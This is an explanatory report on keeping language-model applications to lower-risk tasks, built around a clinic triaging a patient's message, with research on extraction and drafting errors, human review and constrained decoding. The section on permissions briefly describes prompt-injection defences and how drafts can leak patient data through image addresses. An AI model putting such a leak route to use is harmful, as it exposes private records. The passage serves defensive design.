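# Limiting AI applications to lower-risk tasks: keyword extraction, drafting and human review

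## Extraction, drafting and acting: the choices and where they come from

An organisation that builds software on a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) can make the software safer in two ways. It can give the model a simpler task, such as picking the keywords out of a letter instead of answering it. Or it can have a person check the model's output before it takes effect. Both are choices about the application, since the same model can be used in a keyword finder and in a program that answers letters on its own. The *application scope* is what an application lets the model take in, produce and do.

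### One message, four designs

Suppose that a patient writes to her clinic through its website. She started new blood pressure tablets on Monday, since yesterday she gets dizzy when she stands up, and she wants to know whether to skip tonight's dose. She also needs a repeat prescription for her inhaler. The clinic could have software deal with this message in at least four ways:

- A keyword router returns a few words from the message ("new blood pressure tablets", "dizzy", "inhaler"), attaches a label such as "medicines question" and puts the message in the matching staff queue. A nurse reads it there and answers.
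- An answer picker chooses one of the standard answers that the clinic's doctors wrote and approved beforehand, and sends it.
- A drafting tool writes a reply to this particular patient. A clinician reads the draft next to the message, corrects it and sends it.
- An automatic replier writes the reply and sends it, and nobody at the clinic looks at it first.

The keyword router does *extraction*, which means returning words, fields or labels found in a given text without writing new prose. The answer picker also writes nothing new and only chooses from a closed list. *Drafting* means writing new text for a person to edit and use. The clinician who goes over the draft does *human review*, which means checking a model's output before it takes effect (developers often call this "human in the loop"). The automatic replier takes *autonomous action*, which means sending, filing, deciding or executing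 without a person approving that step.

These terms don't fit the designs neatly. The keyword router files the message in a queue without anyone's approval, so it also takes a small autonomous action. If it picks up "inhaler" and misses "dizzy", the message goes in with the prescription requests, and a nurse who would have phoned the patient that afternoon may not see it until later in the week.

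### Where the two measures act

Risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Harm can be a broad category. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, quotes the definition of safety that OpenAI, the company behind the GPT-3 language model, used at the time, and it puts distress and misinformation on the same list as injury and death. An application can also go wrong in more than one way, so its risk per message is a sum over the kinds of error:

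risk = sum of (chance that the error occurs) × (share of such errors that review misses) × (severity of the harm if the error gets through)

Where nobody reviews, the middle factor is 1.

Narrowing the task affects the first factor by limiting which errors can occur. The drafting tool can tell the patient that skipping a dose is harmless when nothing in her message or records supports that. Such unsupported output is called *fabrication*. The keyword router cannot give this advice, provided that the software restricts the model's output to words from the message. *Omission*, in which the output lacks relevant content from the source, remains possible in all four designs. Narrowing often makes errors less severe as well, since a message in the wrong queue usually delays the response by some hours, while wrong advice about a medicine can do more harm. For a patient with chest pain, however,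 the delay itself is harmful.

Review affects the middle factor. The drafting tool produces bad sentences as often as before, but the clinician stops some of them. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 drafts contain false advice about a medicine and clinicians catch 15, so 5 reach patients. If the clinic changes to the keyword router, the 20 fall to zero regardless of how attentive the staff are. But the clinic then also has 1,000 filing decisions that nobody checks, with their own error rate.

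An organisation can set the two measures independently. A receptionist could approve each standard answer before it goes out, or a clinic could leave the keyword router unreviewed and have its clinicians review drafts instead. We can't tell from the definitions how often each task goes wrong or how many errors reviewers catch, which are empirical questions.

### Application review in the GPT-3 period

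Ranking applications by what the model has to do goes back at least to June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software send text to the model and receive text back. GPT-3 could be used for almost any task in English, and OpenAI admitted that it could not foresee every use, so it judged applications one at a time. Its launch announcement, as updated that September, described a mandatory review before an application could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how risky the application was and how open-ended it was. Whether the application's behaviour was open-ended or constrained was a key factor in approval. The constraints that counted in its favour included limits on topic, limits on the length of input and output, and a human in the loop, a list that covers both of the clinic's options.

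The review came with written use-case guidelines. In *Structured Access*, a chapter on how developers can control the use of their models, Shevlane (2022) describes three classes of use. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It disallowed others, such as spam, and decided case by case on uses in between, such as writing social media posts. OpenAI also wanted to keep developers from building open-ended chatbots, but its documentation indicated that a chatbot confined to mathematics questions would probably be approved.

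The handbook also contains an early example of the answer picker, a sample application that answers questions only from a file of answers supplied by the developer. Tingiris concluded from the guidelines that it was "Almost-always approvable", though approval was not guaranteed. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes a similar commercial product, in which the search company Algolia used the model to point people to the part of existing content that answered their question. Pointing to existing text rules out invented answers, but the software can still choose the wrong passage. Algolia's own figure for precision was 91 percent or better on 2.1 million news articles, so up to nine in every hundred passages returned could have been wrong.

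OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* required anyone who published writing produced partly with GPT-3 to explain who had drafted it and who had edited it. A human also had to take ultimate responsibility for the content.

As part of its review, OpenAI used an early version of its application form, since retired, to ask developers how much text a user could enter and how much the model could return. It also asked for a video of the application in use, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, and OpenAI said it had reviewed all of them.

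Some of the limits were very tight, but not all of them effectively restricted the task. In the forum thread *ASR Output Punctuation and Summarization*, a developer who wanted to summarise meetings and lectures quoted guidelines under which OpenAI generally refused summarisers that accepted any text a user submitted. OpenAI sometimes approved one if the input stayed within a paragraph, which it set at 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In another thread, *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer concluded that an application might still be approved if it split a 600-token text into four pieces and sent each separately. If that reading was right, the rule limited the size of each request but did little to limit the task.

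Most of these rules were aimed at misuse. OpenAI worried that users of open-ended applications could effortlessly produce large amounts of customised text for spam or fake grassroots campaigns. The clinic worries instead that an honest patient will receive a wrong answer. OpenAI did recognise that danger. A reply in the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quotes its risk documentation, which first lists false information on matters of safety or health and gives the example of a user who asks whether they are having a medical emergency and gets an incorrect response. Still, the old classes offer only limited support for a clinical design, because OpenAI could write rules against spam without measuring how often a summary leaves out a symptom.

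Other developers set different limits. AI21 Labs, an Israeli model developer, let customers launch without prior approval if they followed its usage guidelines. Its *Responsible use*, in a copy from August 2024, required a person to check any generated text before it went to a public site with an audience of more than 100. A customer service bot could talk to any number of people without this check, as long as it talked to each of them separately, so the clinic's automatic replier would not have needed a reviewer. AI21 Labs was in effect measuring severity by the number of readers, which makes much more sense for propaganda than for advice about medication.

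OpenAI's system of prior approval lasted a little under two and a half years. When OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for the API in November 2021, it kept the review and said it expected to allow more uses over time. In June 2022 the company joined Cohere and AI21 Labs in a statement of principles, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which still listed approval before launch among the ways to enforce usage rules. The changelog under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that from October 25, 2022 developers could launch without waiting for an answer, which OpenAI also told them on a simplified form that asked for about two sentences of description and a short recording. It also shows that two weeks later OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications at all and relied on monitoring for violations. Nothing in the changelog suggests that OpenAI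 had found its ranking of tasks to be wrong, but applying such a ranking became the job of the people who build and approve applications.

### What OpenAI advises now

Much of the old thinking remains as advice. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, in the version of late September 2026, recommends narrowing the range of inputs and outputs, especially by drawing them from trusted sources. A menu of checked options can be more secure than an open text box, and returning something from a validated set of materials can be safer than generating new content. OpenAI's example, which is close to the answer picker, is to send a customer's question to the best-matching support article instead of composing a reply.

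OpenAI also recommends that a person review outputs before use wherever possible, and calls this especially critical in high-stakes domains and for generated code. It says reviewers should know the system's limitations and have whatever they need to verify the output, so a person checking a summary of notes should have easy access to the notes. In the clinic, the draft and the patient's message should therefore be on the same screen. A clinician who sees only the draft can judge whether it reads well and is medically sound in general, but cannot tell that it ignores the dizziness.

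OpenAI makes human review a condition of service for some uses, separately from any legal requirement. Its *Usage policies*, effective November 20, 2026, forbid automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including medicine, without human review. The October 2025 version used the word "decisions" instead of "actions", which appears narrower. The new text covers submissions, transactions and any other step that materially affects a person's safety or access to essential services. On a plain reading, that includes an automatic replier that tells a patient whether to take her tablets. It might also include the keyword router, if putting a message in the wrong queue can delay urgent care, but OpenAI gives no example that settles this.

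Companies that offer OpenAI's models to their own customers have kept some rules in the older style. Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* oblige customers to keep chat applications "grounded or topical", so that users cannot ask the model just any question, and to have a person review generated code before it goes into production.

### The order is a presumption

The designs are listed in order of increasing presumed risk, from the keyword router to the automatic replier. Later evidence may overturn this order, which rests on reasoning about what each design can get wrong and on the judgement of developers who mostly had misuse in mind. OpenAI's advice includes no error rates for the tasks it compares.

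One such presumption, that shorter outputs are safer, has already failed a test. OpenAI at first capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it saw long texts as the main threat, as people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports in a footnote that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and that the company came to believe short texts which amplify misleading content could be the greater risk. OpenAI still advises developers to limit output tokens as a way to reduce misuse. A cap may help in some applications and not in others, so developers should test short outputs before treating them as safe.

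Context can also change which tasks are riskier. In the forum thread on chatbot guidelines, a developer objected that a game character cannot do much harm with false information, and that the rules ignored this. He had a point, at least about false information. Severity depends on who reads the output and what they do with it, so open-ended chat in a game may carry less risk than keyword extraction in a clinic.

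Within the clinic, the ranking is probably weakest where it treats the answer picker as safer than the drafting tool. If the picker sends the dizzy patient an accurate text about repeat prescriptions, she may think someone has read her question and found nothing to worry about. The drafting tool can write something more harmful, but a clinician sees her message before she gets any reply. If the picker chose badly for one urgent message in fifty, and clinicians caught nearly every harmful sentence in the drafts, the clinic would do better with the drafting tool.

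## Step 1: List how each task can cause harm

Whether the keyword router is safer than the drafting tool depends on what happens after each makes a mistake. The clinic can work out much of this before it writes any software by listing the mistakes each design could make and tracing each one to the person it might hurt.

### Following one error to its end

For every error on the list, the clinic asks four questions:

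1. What is wrong in the output? Something may be false or missing, or the words may be right and their label or meaning wrong.
2. Who relies on the output, and does that person also see the source?
3. What does that person do, or fail to do, because of the error, and who gets hurt?
4. Can anyone undo it, and how long do they have?

For the patient with the new blood pressure tablets, part of the list could look like this:

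| Design | Error | Who relies on it | What follows | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword router | "Dizzy" is missing, so the message joins the prescription queue | Staff who work through that queue | Nobody phones her about tonight's dose | Yes, if someone opens the message before the evening |
| Keyword router | Another patient's "no chest pain" comes back as "chest pain" | The nurse on the urgent queue | The nurse opens that message first and others wait | Yes, as soon as she reads it |
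| Answer picker | The software sends the text on repeat prescriptions | The patient | She assumes that the dizziness is harmless | Only if she writes again or phones |
| Drafting tool | The draft tells her, without any basis, to stop the tablets | The clinician, then the patient | If the clinician misses it, she stops her treatment | Easily before sending, by phone afterwards |
| Automatic replier | The reply contains the same advice | The patient | She stops her treatment that evening | Only if someone checks sent replies the same day |

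The last column needs a deadline as well as a yes or no. A misfiled message is still complete and easy to move, but moving it only helps this patient if someone does it before she takes the tablet. The receptionist knows how long a message sits in the prescription queue on a Friday, and the developer probably doesn't, so the receptionist should help the clinic draw up the list.

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, a paper on medical uses, contains two such examples. In one, an intern reads model-written summaries of the night's events just before the morning round. A summary leaves out a brief drop in a patient's oxygen level, and the intern, who has not read the nursing notes, misses it. The harm requires both the omission and the unread notes, so the hospital could prevent it by fixing either. In the other, a nurse uses a model with approved templates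 to draft wound-care instructions. The advice is standard and correct, but this patient has limited dexterity and can't follow it, so checking the text for false statements would not catch the problem.

### Extraction and drafting on five points

The tasks differ first in their range of possible outputs. A router with six labels can make 30 different labelling mistakes (six right answers, five wrong ones for each), and the clinic could trace all of them in a long meeting. A tool that copies phrases could return any of 3,240 unbroken runs of words from an 80-word message, but all of them are the patient's own words. A drafting tool has too many possible outputs to list, so the clinic has to trace kinds of error and accept that it may overlook one.

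Extraction can leave something out, take a phrase out of context, or attach the wrong label. Drafting can lead to the same errors, because a model writing a reply must also select what matters in the message. Drafting can also add things that were not in the message.

The only part of extraction that is easier to check is whether an extracted phrase appears in the message. A nurse can see that at a glance, and software can check it for her. To find a missing phrase, she has to read the whole message and judge what mattered in it. *OmitEHR* (2026) shows how much work that judgement takes. It describes a detector for omissions in model-written summaries of hospital stays. The detector first had to learn what a summary should contain from the choices clinicians made in past summaries. A draft takes even more checking, because the support for a sentence may be in the message, the patient's record,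 a guideline or nowhere.

The tasks also differ in whom their outputs reach. Keywords normally stay inside the clinic, while a reply goes to a patient, who may act on it within minutes or show it to a relative who has the same tablets. Both outputs can be used more widely than planned, for example if someone later uses the keywords to decide how many nurses to schedule.

A user who can steer a drafting tool may misuse it to write almost anything, which was OpenAI's main worry in the GPT-3 period. A keyword router can't write spam, but patients may learn that writing "chest pain" gets a faster answer. A tool that picks names and diagnoses out of letters works just as well on stolen letters.

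### Precision and recall

Two measures distinguish false output from missing output. Suppose 10 of the 100 messages that arrive in a morning are urgent. The router marks 8 as urgent, 6 of them correctly.

*Precision* is the share of what the tool returned that is correct: 6 / 8 = 75 percent.

*Recall* is the share of what the tool should have returned that it did return: 6 / 10 = 60 percent.

The two false alarms waste a few minutes of a nurse's time. The four urgent messages that the router left unmarked may do much greater harm to a patient, and they show up clearly only in the recall figure. They barely affect accuracy, since the router handled 94 of the 100 messages correctly and a tool that never marked anything would get 90 right.

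It is easy to raise either measure by letting the other fall. If the router marked every message, recall would be 100 percent and precision 10 percent. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67 here. F1 gives false alarms and misses the same weight, so a clinic that has traced its errors should look at precision and recall separately. Recall will take more work to measure, because someone has to read all 100 messages rather than just the 8 marked ones.

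### How extraction fails

*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) measured both on a task close to the clinic's. Five open models had to list a patient's current medicines by copying the names from the patient's record. Each of the 200 synthetic patients had a record in four formats, which makes 4,000 runs across the five models. The largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, did best on the raw data, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.993. On the same format, the much smaller Mistral 7B had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of only 0.67, so on average it left out a third of a patient's medicines.

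Omission was the dominant failure in 15 of Pator's 20 combinations of model and format, where precision was higher than recall. Pator concludes that it dominated in all 20, but precision and recall tied in the other five, four of which belong to a model that produced nothing usable. It is less clear how much of the remaining error was fabrication, because the scoring also counts a medicine the patient stopped years ago as a false entry, even though its name appears word for word in the record and only its status is wrong.

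Average scores can hide serious failures. The smaller models levelled off at roughly 7 to 10 medicines, so they failed the patients on the most drugs, who are most at risk from an incomplete list. When Pator gave the 70-billion-parameter model the record as a timeline, its average recall was 0.87. It was perfect for 174 patients but did not get a single medicine right for 25, or one patient in eight. All five models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so newer ones may well do better. But whichever model writes the list, a reader can't tell from the list alone that a medicine is missing.

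Lost negation is harder to measure. If a patient writes that she has no chest pain and the tool returns "chest pain", every returned word is in the source but the meaning is the opposite. Microsoft documents a related fault in its transparency note on key phrase extraction, a service that picks out the main talking points of a text. The service may return a noun without the adjective that modifies it. In Microsoft's example, a review that calls the food delicious and the staff wonderful yields "food" and "wonderful staff". A review that called the food inedible would presumably also yield "food".

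How often any of this happens depends heavily on what the tool has to extract. *Knowledge Graphs Generation from Cultural Heritage Texts* (2025) reports results for the same models on several extraction tasks. F1 was between 0.965 and 0.991 for metadata, between 0.709 and 0.803 for entities such as people and places, and between 0.655 and 0.749 for scholars' hypotheses. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (2026), the larger models found bibliographic references very reliably in two collections of scholarly texts. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026), the best of eight open models reached an F1 of 0.49 under strict scoring when given a bare prompt with a list of the entities and relations to find. Dates of birth and references have clear boundaries and need little interpretation, unlike "the reason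 for this message", which is closer to what the clinic's router must find. An approval form that describes the task only as "extraction" therefore leaves out most of what determines the error rate.

### What drafting adds

A model that drafts text can fabricate information as well as omit it. Pator cites a manual evaluation of model-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which covered 12,999 sentences and found a fabrication rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites work on clinical notes with fabrication rates of 15 to 35 percent. Much of the difference in fabrication rates may come from what researchers count as fabrication. If a note names a diagnosis that the doctor clearly implied but never said, that is a fabrication under a strict rule but a reasonable inference under a looser one. An organisation has to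 choose its rule before it measures anything, and it can't rely on a rate from a study that used a different rule.

Most researchers studying AI-drafted replies to patients have asked clinicians to judge the drafts. An early example is *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. In 2023, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, which an oncologist edited, and then draft the answers. Six radiation oncologists gave 156 ratings in total, with some drafts getting ratings from two physicians. In 11 ratings (7.1 percent), the physician thought the draft would pose a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one, a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the situation was, and fewer were harmful because of gaps in medical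 knowledge.

Mass General Brigham's press release gives the 7.1 percent as the share of replies that could pose "a risk to the patient", which is milder than the paper's wording. It also reports that the physicians considered 82.1 percent of drafts safe, so the share with some safety problem may have been 17.9 percent, more than twice the figure that people usually quote. The study used imaginary patients and a 2023 model, so it is best read as a guide to which errors to look for. It also gives a reason to worry about the second step in the trace, because the edited replies resembled GPT-4's drafts more than the answers that the same physicians had written on their own.

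*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) examines real messages from Ohio State University, where six primary care clinicians began piloting a drafting tool in September 2023. The tool came from Epic, a supplier of patient record systems, and ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Two physicians found faults in how 44.3 percent of 201 drafts delivered information. Among 139 drafts on general matters, 56 had such a fault. Of those, 34 did not address what the patient needed to know, 21 were wrong about how the clinic works, and 11 were, in Lee's word, simply "wrong". A draft could have several faults. The analysts had picked the messages for variety, so these aren't everyday rates, but in this sample failing to address the patient's need was about three times as common as outright false content. Two clinicians left the pilot early, and the others voted unanimously against adopting the tool.

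*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure from Stanford, where a physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts. But half of the sample came from drafts that an automatic checker had already flagged, and the checker flagged only about one in five drafts in the larger set, so 57 percent is not a base rate. The paper also lists 59 error types, based on drafts written in late 2024 and early 2025. This list may be more useful to the clinic than the error figure, as a starting point for its own list.

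Clinicians have rated newer drafting tools more highly. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated answers to 51 selected messages without knowing the source of each answer. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while the hospital's own set-ups with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The study did not establish whether any of the drafts were safe.

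### Advice that nobody asked for

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth College study, is the best evidence on content in AI drafts that a clinician would not have written. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their clinicians, but used nearly all of them for training. The results come from three test sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages, and the hospital did not use the researchers' drafts to answer live messages.

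The researchers adapted precision and recall to compare each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. Precision was the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall was the share of the clinician's reply that was already in the draft. Three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters and no special instructions, had an average precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.26 on one set of real messages. The best commercial result, from Gemini 2.5 Pro on the smaller set of partly synthetic messages, was a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43.

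Clinicians also scored low against each other. On the partly synthetic messages, a colleague's reply scored 0.26 and 0.25 when the researchers treated it as the draft. Much of the mismatch is therefore ordinary disagreement about what to write, and none of these figures is an error rate.

The small models gave a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts, while clinicians gave one in 34 percent of replies. The models gave treatment plans in 82 percent of drafts, compared with 19 percent of clinicians' replies. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of replies, and the models did so in 2 percent of drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might call for some change in diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could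 be pregnant. A keyword tool would at most have returned "constant nausea" and left the physician to interpret it.

It seems that developers can make models less likely to give advice too early. Listing the typical topics of a good reply in the prompt raised symptom questions from 2 to 26 percent of drafts, but it also raised assessments from 89 to 94 percent. Further training on examples of better and worse replies lowered assessments to 28 percent and kept symptom questions at 29 percent. These percentages come from an automatic classifier and from tests on small models, so they may not hold for the strongest current models.

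The tone of a draft can make such advice more convincing. In the Boston study, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words, compared with 34 for the physicians' own answers, and in 31 percent of cases the physicians mistook a draft for a human's work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer replies. Some of them complained that the tone was too nice. Unlike keywords, a warm and thorough answer gives the patient the impression that someone has thought about her case, which is a problem when the content is wrong and nobody has.

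Lawyers face a similar problem with research tools that look up real cases and then write an answer. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) reports that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters fabricated content between 17 and 33 percent of the time in tests from 2024. That was less often than GPT-4 without a case database, but well above what the suppliers' promises implied. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a later test by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which four AI products scored within four points of each other on 200 questions about American law and did better than lawyers. The later test covered other products and used a different scoring scheme, so comparing the two results can't show how much fabrication has fallen.

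### Tests of several tasks on the same models

Extraction studies and drafting studies differ in their models, texts and years, so a fairer test gives the same models both tasks. Some of these tests seem to contradict the presumption that extraction is safer than drafting.

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 35 medical benchmarks. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 (out of 1) on patient communication and between 0.74 and 0.85 on writing clinical notes. They scored only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration and workflow, much of which involves choosing codes and filling in fields. At first glance, the models seem better at drafting than at administrative tasks.

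The scores don't measure the same thing, though. For tasks with a fixed answer, the researchers mostly counted exact matches, so a nearly correct code got no credit. For free text, a jury of three language models gave partial credit, so a pleasant reply with one dangerous sentence could still score well. Also, the best results across all 35 benchmarks came from an extraction task, finding specific information in clinical notes. Assigning billing codes to notes had some of the worst results. The codes usually aren't in the note, so the model has to know the coding system and apply it, which a system that only copies words doesn't have to do.

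*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 clinical tasks and found a similar spread. Without examples in the prompt, the best scores out of 100 were 70.9 for sorting texts into classes, 49.4 for finding entities, 34.7 for summarising, 31.8 for finding events and 9.9 for assigning standard codes. Here too the metrics differ between tasks, so the scores don't show whether finding events is harder than summarising. They do show that models can be very poor at assigning standard codes, even though the output is only a few characters long.

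Wu and colleagues also tested two easy changes to the prompt. Adding five worked examples improved the performance of 91 of the 95 models. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering helped only 11, and *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) identifies fabrication and omission as the main errors in this kind of written reasoning. The clinic might want its router to explain each label, but the explanation would be newly generated text, which brings back the errors that the narrow task was meant to exclude.

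Vals AI tested four AI tools on seven legal tasks in early 2025, using lawyers' performance as a baseline, which makes different tasks somewhat easier to compare. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the tools as a group beat the lawyers at extracting data from documents. The lawyers did better at marking up changes to a contract, scoring 79.7 percent, and at research in EDGAR, the American database of company filings, scoring 70.1 percent. In EDGAR research, the tool has to find the right document before it can copy anything from it, so labelling the task as extraction could be misleading.

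None of these tests measures a missed symptom and an invented instruction on the same scale. Doing so would require the severities from the clinic's own list.

### When the missing word is the urgent one

The keyword router's worst error is to miss the word that makes a message urgent. A method like Microsoft's would work poorly for the patient with the new tablets. It collects the noun phrases in a text and ranks them by how often they occur and which others they occur with. "Dizzy" is an adjective, and she uses it once. By Microsoft's description, the service would be more likely to return "new blood pressure tablets" and "inhaler". Both are accurate, but they would send her to the prescription queue.

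A language model would probably pick out "dizzy", but that word alone does not show how urgent the message is. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), a benchmark in which models compare the urgency of patient messages, includes instructions on what to consider. A patient may write in an alarmed tone about something minor. Someone who saw a doctor about the same problem a few days ago may be able to wait, and two patients with identical symptoms may need different treatment because of their age or earlier diagnoses. Dizziness matters more here because she has just started a blood pressure drug. For another patient, the important fact may be in the record rather than the message.

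Microsoft tells customers not to use key phrase extraction for automatic actions in high-risk situations without human intervention. It says a person should always review the source data when the output affects someone's health, safety or finances. At the clinic, this means a nurse should read the patient's message, because the extracted word "inhaler" alone would not show that anything was wrong. The service also returns no confidence score, so the clinic could not use it to send only the doubtful cases to a nurse.

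The drafting tool can also fail to recognise urgent cases, as GPT-4 did in Boston. A clinician still reads the message before any drafted reply goes out, though the message may wait in a queue, whereas a mistake by the router can determine how long that wait is.

The clinic could prevent most of the harm from this error by letting keywords move a message up the queue but never down. If the software missed the word "dizzy", the patient's message would then keep the place it would have had without the software, except when the router moved other messages ahead of it. That could still delay her a little, so the clinic would also have to limit how long any message can wait before a nurse reads it.

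## Step 2: Hold the software to the narrow task

The clinic's rule is that keywords never move a message down the queue. The clinic could put this rule in the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each message, and the model would probably follow it most of the time. If the clinic instead built the queue with no function for moving a message down, nothing the model writes could break the rule.

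The table lists seven ways of holding software to a task, roughly from the strictest to the loosest. A schema describes the fields an output must have and the kind of value that belongs in each.

| Limit | What it excludes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to send or write | Any action that the software has no means of taking | Errors in the text that staff read |
| Selection from approved answers | Fabricated text | An approved answer to the wrong question |
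| Closed list of labels | Any output that isn't on the list | The wrong label |
| Output forced into a schema | Missing fields, stray prose, words where a number belongs | False values in the right fields |
| Verbatim check | Words that aren't in the source | Omissions, lost negation |
| Length limit | Long outputs | Short false ones |
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing with certainty | Any of these errors, though less often |

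Even a schema enforced without exception can let through a fabricated medicine, which the looser verbatim check would stop. Most applications need several of these limits at once.

### Permissions

The model only produces text, and other software carries out any actions developers have connected to its output. The clinic's drafting tool starts sending replies automatically once someone connects its output to the mail system. Without that connection, even a draft that begins "Send this now" stays on the clinician's screen.

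*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a model has read text from an untrusted person, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper also recommends giving the software no more access than the task needs. For example, a booking assistant can look up free slots in a calendar without seeing the event descriptions.

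The keyword router should have access to only one message at a time and a single function, which raises that message's priority. The clinic should also deny the router's account permission to send or delete messages, so that a programming mistake can't let the router do either.

Developers can easily overlook that a tool without permission to send anything can still leak patient data through its drafts. If a draft contains the address of an image on an outside server, the program that displays the draft may fetch the image, and the address itself can carry patient data to whoever runs the server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this as a known way to leak data from chatbots. Displaying drafts as plain text prevents it.

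### Approved answers and closed labels

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the answer picker's design an action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the result. In their example, a furniture shop's chatbot compares each request with a list of expected ones and carries out the closest match if it is similar enough. The chatbot will turn away some reasonable requests that nobody listed. A cleverly worded request can still match the wrong entry, but the shop presumably put only safe actions on the list.

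That last argument is weaker in a clinic, where a correct answer to the wrong question can do harm. A doctor approves a standard answer for a particular question, but the software may select it for a patient who asked a different one.

A similar design works for longer documents. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their package leaflets, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using the model only to find the relevant passages, which the software then displays unchanged. All the text then comes from the leaflet, but a user could still write a prompt that makes the model skip the passage on who shouldn't take the drug.

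A closed list of labels restricts the software even further, because the output can only be one of perhaps six phrases. The list needs an entry such as "none of these" that sends the message straight to a nurse. Without one, the software will file a complaint about parking under the closest medical label. The clinic can discard any output that isn't on the list, or prevent the model from writing it.

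### How constrained decoding works

The technique for preventing it is *constrained decoding*. It works one token at a time and needs a grammar, meaning a set of formal rules for which outputs are allowed. For every token, the same steps take place:

1. The model assigns a probability to each token that it could write next.
2. The software works out which of these tokens the grammar allows after what the model has already written.
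3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks the next token using the new probabilities, and returns to the first step until the output is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula. In simplified notation, with P for the model's own probability and P′ for the new one:

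P′(token) = P(token) / Z if the grammar allows the token, and 0 otherwise

Z is the sum of P over all allowed tokens.

Suppose the router may return only "medicines question", "prescription request" or "none of these". After reading the dizzy patient's message, the model gives "medicines" a probability of 0.30 as the first token, "prescription" 0.10 and "none" 0.05. The other 0.55 goes to words such as "The" that the model would use to start a sentence. The software sets that 0.55 to zero, so Z is 0.45 and the probabilities of the three labels become 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

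Both the right label and the wrong one have become more than twice as likely. For whole answers, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the probability of the correct answer after constraining is its original probability divided by the product of all the Z values along the way. Since no Z exceeds 1, accuracy can't fall, provided that the prompt and the expected format stay the same and the grammar permits the correct answer. If the clinic forgot to list a label, the proof doesn't apply, and the router will always be wrong on messages that need that label.

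In the proof, an answer in the wrong format also counts as wrong. For a clinic, a wrong format and a wrong label are very different errors. If the software returns a sentence beginning with "The" instead of a label, the fault is visible and someone reads the message. The constraint turns some of these visible faults into wrong labels that look like any other label.

Constrained decoding can also distort longer outputs. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) traces the distortion to steps where the model gave the allowed tokens very little total probability (Z), because dividing by a small Z magnifies what may have been a nearly arbitrary preference among them. An early forced choice then affects everything the model writes after it.

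### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Recent measurements of this disagree. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six models that anyone can download on problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered in ordinary prose, in JSON (a common format for structured data) and in three other formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing it with a grammar lowered accuracy by about 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but one of those three, GPT-5.4 nano, lost a lot when the software enforced formats other than JSON.

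*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three downloadable models on 200 mathematics problems. Asking for JSON had little effect or helped, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the effect varies so much between models, an average across other people's models is a poor guide to how the clinic's own will perform.

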